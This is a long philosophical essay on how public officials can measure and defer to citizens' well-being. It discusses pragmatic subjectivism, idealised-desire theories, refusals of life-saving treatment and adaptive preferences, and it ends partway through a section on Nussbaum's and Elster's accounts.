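Haybron and Tiberius need only claim that citizens are wrong about their own good less often than officials are, but even that depends on what well-being is. This is a serious problem for the argument from knowledge. If subjectivism is true, a woman who values her garden can hardly be wrong to think it is good for her, provided she knows what she values. If the best life is one of philosophical contemplation, most citizens are badly wrong and a ministry of philosophers might do better. Officials who cannot tell which theory is true could still argue for deferring to citizens because people know more about their own lives than any ministry does and have more reason to care how those lives turn out. Deferring for that reason is sensible, but it will turn out to be right only if people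 learn the truth about well-being from living their own lives.

The argument from respect does not depend on this bet. An architect can build a house to her client's taste without a theory of beauty, and even without thinking he has good taste, because it is his house. Similarly, an official who defers to people because they have authority over their own affairs does not have to show that their values are accurate. Hersch notes that deference to citizens is much of the rationale for pragmatic subjectivism, but his objections treat people's values as evidence of their well-being, as the argument from knowledge does. In his earlier thesis, he conceded that going by preferences might respect autonomy more than other measures would, but said that this would not make preferences a better measure of well-being. He is right, but an official who defers out of respect is not trying to find the most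 accurate measure.

An official who defers to people's values cannot entirely ignore whether those values are accurate. If she learned that what people value has no connection with what is good for them, she could still promote it out of respect, but she could no longer claim to be making anyone better off, so it would be odd to call her policy a well-being policy. Pragmatic subjectivists therefore need people's values to be at least roughly right, even if they do not need to prove it in each case.

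Hersch's question about identifying personal welfare values matters for both arguments. An official can answer it in part by asking a person which of her values are of this kind. She will answer using her own idea of what it means for her life to go well, so the official doesn't need his own. But many people have never separated these values from the rest. A mother who says that her daughter's happiness is her own happiness may not know whether she wants it for her daughter's sake or for her own.

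The official also has to choose how to word the question. "Would you be less happy without it?" will suit a hedonist better than an Aristotelian, while "Would your life be less worthwhile?" may lead people to mention duties they regard as a sacrifice. He can reduce the influence of his own theory by trying several wordings, but if the answers differ, he has to decide which wording is closest to what he wants to know.

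### Endorsed veridical experiences

Hersch would rather rely on all the main theories a little than on one of them completely. He compares the problem to three sports fans who want to watch television together. Amy likes basketball because it is a ball game, Ben likes tennis because the players do not touch each other, and Casey likes relay racing because it is a team sport. They can all watch volleyball. Hersch looks for a similar compromise between theories of well-being. He takes what he sees as the central commitment of each family of theories, leaves out the details that its defenders add to deal with counterexamples, and turns the commitments into three requirements:

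- **Experience:** only a person's experiences can contribute to her well-being. This is the commitment he finds in hedonism and other theories on which well-being is a matter of mental states.
- **Endorsement:** only states of affairs that she endorses can contribute to it. This comes from desire theories, though people can endorse something without exactly wanting it.
- **Existence:** only things that actually occur can contribute to it. This is meant to satisfy objective list theorists.

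For the purposes of policy, then, well-being consists of "endorsed veridical experiences", meaning experiences that a person approves of and that are not illusions. A man's enjoyment of his friends' company qualifies if he is glad to have those friends, unless they secretly despise him and the friendships are therefore an illusion.

Hersch had the most trouble with the existence requirement, because objective list theorists have little in common. Requiring that things be objectively good for a person would be circular, since officials would then have to know what is objectively good. Requiring that they be human excellences would suit Aristotelians but exclude others, such as the economist Amartya Sen, whose capabilities approach concerns what people are able to do and to be. Hersch's solution is broad enough to include them all, but it captures little of what objectivists believe. The man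 whose strongest wish is to count blades of grass meets every requirement, because he endorses his counting, experiences it and counts real grass, but most objectivists would still say that he is wasting his life.

Objectivists also believe that some things are good for people who do not care about them. In Hall's example, Hersch's official could count the friendships from the woman's athletic years only as far as she endorsed them at the time. The compromise in effect lets each theorist veto a proposed benefit, so none of them can add one that the others reject. It is therefore less like the volleyball case than it first appears, because a fan of ball games does not usually think that the other two are missing anything important.

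The experience requirement also has odd results. If a researcher's work makes it possible to cure a disease but she never finds out, then on Hersch's account the cure adds nothing to her well-being, because she never experiences it as her accomplishment. Hersch finds this reasonable, and points out that without some such limit, the well-being of someone alive now could depend on the colour of Uranus in the year 20,000. Scanlon thought it implausible that anybody could have a duty to improve that person's life by changing the planet's colour.

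But suppose the researcher has a colleague who dies happy because someone has told him, falsely, that his work led to a cure. On Hersch's account, neither of them gains anything from a cure, because she never experienced hers and his never happened. If both cared about curing the disease and not merely about hearing that they had, then by their own standards her life went much better than his in this respect. A pragmatic subjectivist can accept this, and can also accept that a cure did nothing for a third colleague, a hedonist who never heard that her work had succeeded, because she would say so herself.

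Hersch claims only that officials can use his account to choose measures of well-being, not that it is true. Few policies depend on successes that people never hear about. He does not claim to have found the right measure, but he suspects that the best one would be an index with a component for each requirement. Someone would still have to decide how much each component should count. A council that used the index to choose between the garden and the workshops would find that both provide real experiences that residents endorse, but it would still need to know how much those experiences were worth to them.

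### Trade-offs and contexts

Kwarciński (2019) argues in *On the Importance of the Philosophy of Well-being* that the theories agree less than Haybron and Tiberius suppose. Desire theorists who count only informed desires end up with much the same list as objectivists, because people who know the facts and think carefully usually want health, happiness and good relationships. But a strict hedonist lists only pleasure, and a desire theorist who counts whatever people actually want has no list and must count a smoker's wish for a cigarette even if it will make him ill. Kwarciński adds that if the theories did agree, officials could pick any of them and would not need to be neutral.

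He thinks trade-offs are a harder problem. Even if everyone agrees that health, friendship and employment are good, a government must still decide how much of one to give up for another. Haybron and Tiberius give the example of a planning commission that learns that quiet streets may encourage friendships among neighbours. Kwarciński objects that people in a town have conflicting interests. He mentions the debate in France over banning religious clothing at beaches and swimming pools, where any decision will be good for some people and bad for others.

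Pragmatic subjectivists can say that the ban harms a woman by her own standard if she thinks her life would go worse if she had to swim uncovered or stay at home. Another bather's wish that she would dress differently does not count, because it is mostly about the woman's life rather than the bather's own. A planning decision is harder, since the shopkeeper who loses passing trade and the family that gains a safe street are both concerned with their own lives. But objectivists also have to weigh friendship against income, and they cannot work out how to do that from a list of goods.

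Kwarciński also claims that pragmatic subjectivism is not neutral because it is itself a theory of well-being. This is partly because it directs officials to values instead of preferences, and partly because Tiberius has defended a theory of well-being based on values. The second reason is weak, since someone can believe a theory without thinking that governments should act on it, just as a judge can be a Catholic without ruling by Catholic doctrine. The first is stronger, but a man who thinks his life goes well whenever he gets what he wants could hold this as a value, and officials would then have reason to take his preferences seriously.

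Kwarciński's own solution is to measure both sides. He gives each person a score *S* for how happy or satisfied she is and a score *Q* for how much she has of the goods on an objective list. Her well-being is whichever is lower:

*HWB* = min(*S*, *Q*)

Suppose that the woman in Hall's example scored 8 on both *S* and *Q* when she was well. After her illness she is as satisfied as ever, so *S* is still 8, but *Q* has fallen to 5, and her well-being has fallen from 8 to 5 with it. An official who used this measure would not conclude that the illness had made little difference. Officials who use it also cannot claim that a man is doing well just because he has what experts think he should want. If he has all of that and is miserable, so that *S* is 3 and *Q* is 9, his well-being is only 3, and giving him more of the same will not raise it.

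Officials can use this formula only if they already have a list of objective goods and a scale on which a 5 for satisfaction means as much as a 5 for quality of life. Kwarciński admits that the formula leaves some comparisons open. It gives a person with scores of 6 and 8 the same well-being as one with 6 and 7, although the first has a higher total and the second has a smaller gap between scores. Pragmatic subjectivists will have the more basic complaint that even if the woman says her life is going as well as it ever did, the official will have to disagree because of his list.

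The philosopher Anna Alexandrova doubts that officials usually need to measure well-being as a whole. According to Hersch, she argues in *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017) that what people mean by well-being depends on the context, and that researchers should develop "mid-level theories", which apply general theories to particular kinds of people in particular circumstances. A hospice manager, for example, needs to know what well-being is for dying patients. She can decide about pain relief and visiting hours without considering whether her patients' lives are going better than schoolchildren's.

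Hersch agrees that most officials can work this way, but not those who divide the national budget. A prime minister who moves money from schools to hospices has to compare the two if she cares how much good the money does. She could decide by fairness instead, but then she would not be deciding by well-being. Mid-level theories also leave some of the original problem unsolved. Two patients in the same hospice may disagree about whether being alert is worth more pain. A theory of well-being for dying people would have to either favor one answer or leave the choice to each patient. If it leaves the choice to them, it is a local version of pragmatic subjectivism.

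### How can officials find out what people value?

Officials might be able to defer to people's values just by asking how satisfied they are with their lives, since each person will answer by his or her own standard. The Happier Lives Institute's *life satisfaction theories* argues that a life satisfaction theory is the only theory of well-being on which people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. A hedonist, for example, thinks that pleasure is good for people even if they disagree. The essay then rejects the subjectivism of life satisfaction theories as implausible.

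A satisfaction rating does not show what it reflects. If a resident gives her life seven out of ten, the council does not learn whether she would prefer a garden or a workshop. Officials would have to build one of them and see whether ratings rose, and even then the rise might be due to the weather or to people having found a dime that morning.

Another method is to ask people what trade-offs they would make. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot listed 136 aspects of well-being drawn from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists. They then asked about 4,600 people in the United States to choose between pairs of hypothetical options that differed in some of these aspects, and used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave each one. For example, if someone is indifferent between one more point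 of health and two more points of free time, a point of health is worth twice as much to her as a point of free time. Happiness and life satisfaction received high weights, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, freedom and living by one's moral values.

These results support the view that people care about more than how they feel. They also show why Hersch's question about how to identify personal welfare values is hard to postpone. Someone who gives high weight to being a good person may, like Korva, see it as a sacrifice or as part of living well, and her choices will look the same either way. A survey that served pragmatic subjectivism would have to ask people what they would choose for the sake of their own lives, and they might not be able to answer.

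Pooling the answers can also make a change look like a loss for someone who gains by her own values. Suppose 60 residents give quiet a weight of 0.8 and achievement a weight of 0.2, while 40 residents do the opposite. The average weights are 0.56 for quiet and 0.44 for achievement. If a policy takes one point of quiet from a woman in the smaller group and gives her one point of achievement, she gains 0.6 by her own weights (0.8 − 0.2), but an index that uses the average weights will show a loss of 0.12 (0.44 − 0.56). Average weights are much easier to estimate and may do little harm where people agree. Where people disagree, officials who use them are judging the minority's lives mostly by the majority's values.

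Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index judges everyone by the same nine areas of life, weighted equally. These include health, education, time use, community and culture, as well as psychological well-being. Researchers set a level that counts as enough for each indicator, and count a person as happy if she has enough in about two-thirds of them by weight. This leaves some room for different ways of living, since a farmer with little schooling and a busy official with little free time can both count as happy. The index may match what most Bhutanese care about, but a pragmatic subjectivist would want to see that people had been asked, and would worry about anyone it did not fit.

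Whoever writes such a list has some influence over the result. Kwarciński warns that a government can hide its own view of the good life behind talk of serving citizens' values, and it could do this by leaving things out of a questionnaire. One response is to let the people whose lives will be measured help design the measure. Alexandrova and Mark Fabian defend this in *Democratising Measurement* (2022), which draws on their work with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship. People who had lived through hardship worked with the charity's staff and with researchers to decide what it means to thrive in those circumstances.

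People who help design a measure can object to a question before anyone uses it, and can add things researchers would not have thought of. But a charity can work closely with only a few of the people it serves, and those who volunteer may be more confident or less desperate than the rest. If the next person who asks for help has different priorities, the staff would be judging her life by standards that others in her position chose. The staff could avoid this by using the shared measure to decide which services to offer and asking her what she wants from them. Asking every applicant takes time, however, and a charity may have thousands.

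## How can a person's values be mistaken, and what may others do about it?

Even if a charity asks each applicant what she wants, she may later regret her answer. People can be mistaken about their own good in at least five ways, and what others may do about it depends partly on the kind of mistake.

Sometimes a person has a false belief about how to get what they value. A man who wants to protect his heart may spend money every month on a vitamin that does nothing for it. His goal is not mistaken, and he would stop buying the pills if he knew they did not help.

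People also wrongly predict what an outcome will be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. People make the opposite mistake when they have no wish to try something they would love, such as pineapple in Sobel's example. Healthy people often make similar mistakes about what it would be like to be ill.

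Others know the facts but act against their own priorities. Raibley mentions compulsive shoppers and hand-washers, whose urges are very strong when they act but have little to do with what they care about. A milder case is a father who wants above all to be close to his children but spends every evening looking at his phone.

A person's values can also clash, or fail to suit her. A woman who values both a career at sea and being home for her children's bedtimes cannot have much of both. A shy man may long to become a politician and then find that he dreads knocking on voters' doors. Neither has chosen anything foolish, and someone else might live happily by the same values.

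Finally, a person may care about something that is not worth caring about. The usual example is a man who counts blades of grass. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, also cites G. E. Moore's drunkard, who takes intense pleasure in breaking crockery, and Thomas Nagel's intelligent man, whom a brain injury reduces to the state of a contented infant. A carer satisfies all the desires he has left. Nagel thinks the injury is a misfortune for him, even though he doesn't mind it.

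These mistakes can be hard to tell apart from outside. An official who knows only that a smoker buys a packet a day cannot tell why. The smoker may underestimate the risk, or wrongly expect to be miserable for years if he stops. He may long to stop but give in every morning. He may value both a long life and the friends he smokes with. Or he may know all the facts and value his cigarettes more than a few more years of old age, which some objectivists would also call a mistake.

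### Which mistakes can subjectivists recognise?

Any subjectivist can explain why buying the vitamin is a mistake, since the man wants a healthy heart and the pills will not give him one. The marriage is harder to fault, because on the simplest desire theory, marrying is good for the woman if she badly wants it, even if the marriage later frustrates many of her other desires. A subjectivist who thinks that marrying him was never good for her has to appeal to what she would have wanted if she had known what the marriage would be like.

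Like the addict in Parfit's example, the hand-washer is a problem for simple desire theories. Raibley accepts that the washing can be harmful overall under these theories, but they still imply that each wash greatly benefits the man at the time. Subjectivists who base well-being on a person's values avoid this problem, because the man does not value the washing. They can also explain why the woman who goes to sea may be making a mistake, since she might realise more of what she values in a job on land.

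No subjectivist can say that the drunkard is mistaken simply because breaking crockery is worthless. According to Heathwood, some subjectivists, including Rawls, who invented the grass-counter, accept that a life spent on worthless activities can be good for the person living it. Heathwood thinks this is easier to accept once we remember that a life can be good for someone without being morally good or showing any excellence. Other philosophers hold a hybrid theory, on which people benefit only from things that they want or like and that are also worth wanting. On this theory, the drunkard gains nothing from breaking crockery, and a student bored by *King Lear* gains nothing from watching it.

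### Advice from a fully informed self

Many subjectivists deal with mistakes by idealisation, which means counting the desires a person would have if she were better informed. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how one can arrive at such a theory. A person may want a strong drug while knowing nothing of its long-term effects, so instead of treating whatever she desires as good for her, we might count only what she would desire if she knew the facts about it. But she would also need to know about the alternatives, be able to understand the information, and have experienced what each option is like. By then the imaginary person may have little in common with her. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self may want a difficult problem to work on, but this hardly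 shows that having one would be good for the labourer.

The philosopher Peter Railton's solution is to ask the informed self for advice. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, quotes his account. Railton takes an actual person, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about his own psychology, circumstances and history. Railton calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, given A's actual situation:

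*x* is good for A if and only if A+ would want A, as A actually is, to want *x*.

The double "want" matters because what an informed self wants can differ from what it wants the actual person to want. If A is lost in the hills, a map would be good for him. A+ already knows the way and doesn't need a map, but he would want A to want one. Similarly, the labourer's informed self can love theorems but advise him to take up gardening. In Sobel's example, the woman's informed self would know how the marriage would turn out and would want her to stop wanting it.

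The philosopher David Enoch asks why subjectivists should idealise at all. As Sobel explains the objection, it makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the correct time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch could not be wrong and there would be no reason to improve it. Enoch thinks a subjectivist should see desires this way, since they are what makes things good for people. Sobel replies with the example of testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours and change the order so that she learns what each one tastes like, without assuming that one flavour is the right answer. Similarly, the woman who wants to get married has a false picture of the marriage, and idealisation lets her react to the real one.

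Other critics doubt that full information would settle what A+ wants. Richard Brandt proposes asking what people would want after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which they confront their desires with the relevant facts. He applies this to a Harvard professor who has a job offer from Los Angeles. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how they are presented. Suppose the professor would take the job after reading that he would spend ninety minutes a day in traffic, but refuse it after watching a film of the drive. Then "what he would want if he knew the facts" has no single answer. Loeb (1995) also discusses the problem of how to present the information.

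Sobel himself had earlier rejected the approach as unworkable, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Rosati (1995) reached a similar conclusion. Both argued that an adviser would have to know what each possible life is like for the person living it, and that nobody could hold all these points of view together. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, illustrates the problem with the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A person needs certain sensibilities to appreciate the first and has to lack them to appreciate the second. To fully appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so much between them that she would have no stable personality with which to prefer either.

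Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. But Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), also argues that the limits these theories remove help shape what people can value. For example, someone who had lived through a thousand first loves might not see much value in another.

Even if an adviser of this kind could exist, people might have no reason to listen to her. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. According to Norlin's summary of Rosati, her adviser must be able to empathise with the friends to understand how this makes them feel. If the woman herself lacks empathy, she may care no more about the advice than someone who hates chocolate cares that an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to order a chocolate pie. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's motives include their ideals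 about what sort of person to be. This reply helps if the woman wishes she were kinder, but not if she is happy as she is.

The objection is awkward for Railton, who held that a person's good must have some appeal for him and called any account that denies this "intolerably alienated". Loeb argues that Railton's idealisation undermines this requirement.

Shemmer's own worry is that Railton does not say how A+ should adapt his wishes to A's situation. If A+ wanted leisure for himself and hard work for A, we would suspect him of wanting A to suffer, and would not conclude that hard work was good for A. Railton could require A+ to be benevolent. But being benevolent means wanting what is good for the other person, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

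### Why stop at moderate information?

Haybron and Tiberius avoid most of these difficulties because they ask only what people would accept if they were moderately informed and reflective. An official can often find this out by explaining the main facts to some of these people and giving them time to think. Still, if some information improves people's judgement, it may seem arbitrary to stop at a moderate amount.

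Part of the answer is that the two theories have different purposes. Railton is defining a person's good, and it would be strange if that depended on whether somebody had explained the facts to her for an hour or a week. Haybron and Tiberius are asking when officials may act in her name, and rules about permission often have rough thresholds. For example, a surgeon has to tell a patient the main risks of an operation, but the patient can consent without a medical degree.

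Idealising a person's desires too much would also defeat the purpose of asking her what she wants. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, warns that once theorists start excluding mistaken desires, they find it hard to avoid appealing to an ideal observer. They then lose the connection between a person and her well-being that made desire theories attractive. To address this, he distinguishes the central concerns that make someone who she is from her more peripheral ones. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a theory that limited information to what the person is capable of knowing.

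As with the man who was misinformed about the clinic, a pragmatic subjectivist could allow only corrections that the person would herself accept after a conversation that someone could actually have with her. The woman would probably accept that she had been wrong about her fiancé, but she might not accept the wishes of a self with unlimited imagination. This principle explains why officials should stop short of full information, but not exactly where they should stop. The woman might need ten minutes to find out about her fiancé, or three years. An official who can choose between a leaflet and a six-week course may be tempted to choose whichever gets the answer he wants.

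*On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, doubts that any idealised version of a person has special authority. On this view, people can choose how much weight to give to what hypothetical versions of themselves would think, but they can still make mistakes in pursuing what they already value. If this is right, any limit on how far to idealise a person is partly a choice. Imagining the person with only moderately more information has the advantage that they can usually understand the resulting correction and object to it.

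### Criticising values from within

In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), Valerie Tiberius develops a theory that allows much criticism of people's values without appealing to a fully informed adviser. On this theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils values that suit her, taken together and over time. To value something fully, in Tiberius's sense, is to want it, have the right feelings about it, and judge that it matters in one's life. A value suits someone badly if her desires, feelings and judgement about it do not match, or if she cannot pursue it along with the other things she values.

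The shy politician thinks public life is important but feels averse to it. A friend might suggest that he serve the same value in another way, perhaps by doing research for a campaign. The woman who wants to go to sea could give up one of her aims, or change her idea of what it takes to be a good mother. If she decided that long holidays with her children mattered more than bedtimes, she might fulfil both values reasonably well. In each case a friend can appeal to other things the person cares about, without claiming that politics or sailing is worthless.

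This kind of criticism depends on knowing someone well. A friend may know whether the woman would be content with long holidays, but a ministry could not, and would be presumptuous to try. The theory also gives little basis for criticising values that fit together but seem bad. Suppose a man cares only about money and winning, has plenty of both, and enjoys himself. Tiberius could warn him that most people come to need friends, but that prediction may be false of him. If deprivation had taught someone to expect little, it would be equally hard to criticise their modest aims by appealing to their own values.

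### The economists' version

Economists run into similar problems when people choose inconsistently. If someone picks cake when the cake is at the front of a canteen and fruit when the fruit is at the front, her choices do not show which is better for her. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to rank options despite such inconsistencies. They describe each choice by the options available and by the circumstances, such as the order of the dishes, and then apply the following rule:

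*x* ranks above *y* if and only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is also available.

Suppose the woman in the canteen never chooses soup when fruit is available. Fruit then ranks above soup. But neither fruit nor cake ranks above the other, because she sometimes chooses each when both are available. The ranking is incomplete, and an economist using it could not say whether the canteen should put the fruit first.

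To make the ranking more complete, Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to set aside mistaken choices. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. This mistake doesn't show that the visitors want to be run over. If the woman chose cake only on days when it was wrongly labelled sugar-free, an economist could ignore those choices and rank fruit above cake.

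This works well for false beliefs, since an economist can check what the label said. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) criticise economists who also try to recover the preferences people would have had without psychological interference. They argue that this "purification" presupposes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. But someone who reasoned perfectly might still find cake more tempting when it was in front of her. Logic doesn't require her to want the cake equally wherever it is, so there may be no error to remove and no hidden preference to discover.

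Bernheim and Rangel can answer that they do not need a hidden preference, because they leave options unranked when choices conflict and there is no evidence of a mistake. The criticism applies more clearly to an economist who discards the choice of cake as a failure of self-control, because he needs some reason to think the cake was the mistake rather than the fruit. He could ask the woman what she values. If she is trying to eat less sugar, taking the cake was a mistake by her own standard, but if she is trying to stop worrying about her weight, the mistake may have been taking the fruit. If she doesn't care, neither choice was a mistake.

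### Refusing life-saving treatment

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that God forbids blood transfusions. Suppose a Witness who has just given birth is losing a lot of blood and refuses a transfusion, although her doctors tell her she will probably die without one. The doctors should first look for the more ordinary kinds of mistake. If she thinks another treatment would work just as well, they should tell her that it wouldn't. If her relatives are answering for her, they should speak to her alone. But she may understand everything and still believe it is better to die obedient to God than to live longer after breaking his law.

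If so, a pragmatic subjectivist cannot justify a forced transfusion as a benefit to her, because it would make her life worse by her own standard, and a moderate amount of information and reflection would not change that standard. A doctor who gave her the blood for her own good would be judging her life by his values.

Some patients' standards are harder to interpret. In 1963 Jessie Jones, a 25-year-old Jehovah's Witness with a baby, had lost about two-thirds of her blood. J. Skelly Wright, an American appeals court judge, allowed a hospital in Washington to give her a transfusion. He went to see her, and the only words he could hear clearly were "Against my will". When he asked whether she would oppose the transfusion if the court allowed it, she indicated, as far as he could tell, that it would not then be her responsibility. He reasoned that she wanted to live, and that her religion might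 forbid only her consent to the transfusion.

If he was right, the transfusion may have made her life better even by her own standard. The same could be true of a Witness who sees obedience as a sacrifice for God rather than part of what makes her own life go well. Pragmatic subjectivists can still object to forcing a transfusion on either of them, because agent sovereignty also covers what happens to people's bodies. But they would have to object that the doctors overrode the patient's decision, and could not also say that the blood did her no good.

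An objectivist might reply that many more years with her child would be good for the woman whatever she believes. He could still refuse to force her, and then he and the pragmatic subjectivist would disagree only about whether the doctors had let her give up something good for her. He has a stronger reply if her belief about God is false, because she would then be making a factual mistake, like the man who buys useless vitamins. The objectivist might ask why doctors should correct the man's mistake but defer to hers.

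The man can check the evidence about vitamins, but the woman and her doctors do not agree on what would count as evidence about what God commands. If doctors could assume that her religion was false, a devout doctor could assume that his own was true and treat his patients accordingly. The objectivist can reply that she may be mistaken even if nobody can prove it to her. Pragmatic subjectivists have to accept this, and also that some people will die because of mistakes that others could have prevented.

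### Inform, deliberate, set a default or forbid

Officials who think people are making a mistake can inform them, help them deliberate, set a default or forbid the choice. Each of these options usually requires stronger assumptions than the one before it.

An official who informs a smoker about the risks of smoking has to be right about those risks and has to assume that the smoker would want to know. The information will help if the smoker has underestimated the danger, but not if he already knows it and cannot stop. The official must also decide how to present the risk. As Velleman's objection suggests, a percentage may affect the smoker differently from a photograph of a diseased lung.

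An official who wants people to deliberate must also assume that they will judge better after discussion, and that the organisers can be fair. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report on a deliberative poll they held in the United States in 2019. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend reading balanced briefing materials, talking in small moderated groups and questioning experts. These voters and a control group that did not attend answered the same questions before and after the weekend.

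Some changes were very large. Among Republicans who deliberated, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live permanently in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The control group's views changed much less, so the weekend probably caused the changes, not events in the news.

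These results show that people's first answers can be far from their informed ones, but the questions were about policies. A voter who turned against the bonds may have learned that they would cost more than she thought, and may still care about poor children as much as before. The poll is therefore better evidence that people are mistaken about means than that they are mistaken in their values. Comparison with the control group also does not show whether the information, the discussion or the company of people with different politics changed people's answers.

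An official who sets a default has to assume he knows what most people would want if they thought about it, because those who do nothing will get what he chose. For example, a hospital could book every smoker into a session on quitting unless they declined. This would help smokers who long to stop but never make an appointment, and it would be little trouble for those content to smoke if declining were easy. Defaults can also change what people want, so the smokers' later approval would not prove that the hospital had guessed correctly what they wanted beforehand.

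An official who forbids something for people's own good has to either assume that nearly everyone who would choose it would be better off without it by their own standards, or be willing to override those who would not. That assumption is sometimes reasonable. Hardly anyone values lead in household paint, so people would readily accept a ban if they knew what lead does to children. A ban on cigarettes would override smokers who know the risks and still prefer to smoke, though a government might defend it on the grounds that smoke harms others. A law that forbade competent adults to refuse blood transfusions would be much harder to defend as a benefit to them, since many of the people it affected would have refused on principle.

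## Should policy defer to people who have come to accept too little?

A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood usually knows what she is giving up and why, but other people ask for little because they have never had much to choose from. Philosophers call a preference or value adaptive if someone formed it by adjusting to a narrow or unjust set of options. Adaptive preferences are a problem for the view that policy should follow people's own values, because those who have adjusted most to having little may then get the least.

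The best-known evidence is a survey from 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, in which the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people near Calcutta to rate their own health. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum, citing Sen, reports that 45.6 per cent of the widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of the widows did so, and none of them chose "indifferent", yet widows tended to have particularly poor health and nutrition.

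Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explains how people might come to give such answers. If they see no prospect of change, it makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, since this spares them disappointment. Sen thinks an underfed and overworked woman is badly off even if she has stopped minding, so an official who measured well-being by happiness or satisfied desire would overlook much of her deprivation.

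### What the survey can show

Taken at face value, the answers would mean that widowers were about eighteen times as likely as widows to be in poor health. That is hard to believe, and an official would have been foolish to use the answers to decide who needed a doctor. But no one can tell from them why so few widows complained. A widow may have thought she was well because she compared herself with other hungry women. She may have known she was weak but not wanted to tell a stranger. Or she may have stopped caring about her health.

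She has an adaptive preference only in the last case. In the first she has a false belief, which a medical examination could correct, and in the second she may want better health as much as anyone. In course notes that quote the figures, a teacher at Pomona College records a student's suggestion that the women had other priorities and were not really mistaken about what they needed.

The widows and widowers may also have differed in age and health. Widows in India remarry much less often than widowers, according to the Indian economics website MacroScan. If the healthier widowers near Calcutta had remarried, those who remained would have been unusually old or ill, while the widows would have included many healthy young women whom custom kept from remarrying. This might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so large.

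Sen shows how a famine survey can mislead. During the famine, a researcher asked people who were receiving cooked food as relief which of their relatives had died, and they named more men than women. But more women than men seem to have been receiving relief, and a woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family. A woman with a husband, a son and a daughter, for example, has two male relatives and one female one. The women would therefore have named more men even if both sexes had died at the same rate. According to Sen, fuller data suggest that the famine killed men and women in about the usual proportions.

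Later data do not show the same pattern as the 1944 survey. *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India* (Agrawal and Keshri 2014) used a national survey from 2004 and found that illness was 13 per cent more common among older widows than among older widowers, although the widows were much less likely to seek treatment. This does not refute the earlier survey, because it covers a different population sixty years later. But whatever kept widows from reporting illness in 1944 does not seem to be a permanent part of widowhood in India.

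Death rates are better evidence of deprivation, since they do not depend on what anyone says about her health. Sen calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women in the 1980s if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. He also finds that Indian girls and women under 35 had higher death rates than males of the same age, especially in childhood. These figures support his claim that many women got too little food and care, but not his claim about their attitudes, because a three-year-old who gets less food than her brother has not come to accept having less.

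### Can pragmatic subjectivists set the problem aside?

Haybron and Tiberius set adaptive preferences aside, arguing that they are a problem for every subjectivist approach. This is a fair answer to economists who want policy to follow preferences, since their view has the same problem, but not to Sen or Nussbaum, who do not measure people's good by their attitudes. Adaptation also casts doubt on Haybron and Tiberius's own claim that people's values tend not to be radically mistaken. Ordinary mistakes might cancel out across a large population, but adaptive ones would mostly lead people to ask for too little, and would be most common among the poor, whom many well-being policies aim to help.

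Officials can avoid part of the problem by going by people's values instead of their preferences. A woman may prefer to eat last and least, but also value her health and want to see her children grow up, which gives her reasons of her own to eat more. But she may instead have come to value self-denial, or may not think of her life as separate from her family's. Sen reports the common observation that a typical rural Indian woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing. An official who asked what she valued for her own welfare might therefore learn mainly about the interests of her husband and sons.

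Some scholars conclude that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in such societies. Sen disagrees, partly because people's sense of their own interests varies within a society and can change sharply, for example when women take paid work outside the home. He also points out that hunger and disease harm a woman whether or not she is inclined to answer questions about her welfare.

The argument from respect looks safer, because a poor woman still has authority over her own life. An official who told her that her values did not count would be treating her much as her family always had. But the consent test means less if officials have limited people's alternatives. For example, a state might keep girls out of school for generations and then cite their mothers' low expectations. Haybron and Tiberius therefore need a way to tell when officials should worry that a person has accepted too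 little.

### Three diagnoses of one marriage

Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought that the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it once they had left their own families for their husbands' homes. For some of that time she still thought she might have children. She eventually left and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Suppose an official had met her while she still thought she should stay.

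The philosopher Jon Elster would ask how she had come to think so. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes without deciding to or noticing, because it is uncomfortable to want what he cannot have. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience that something is not worth having.

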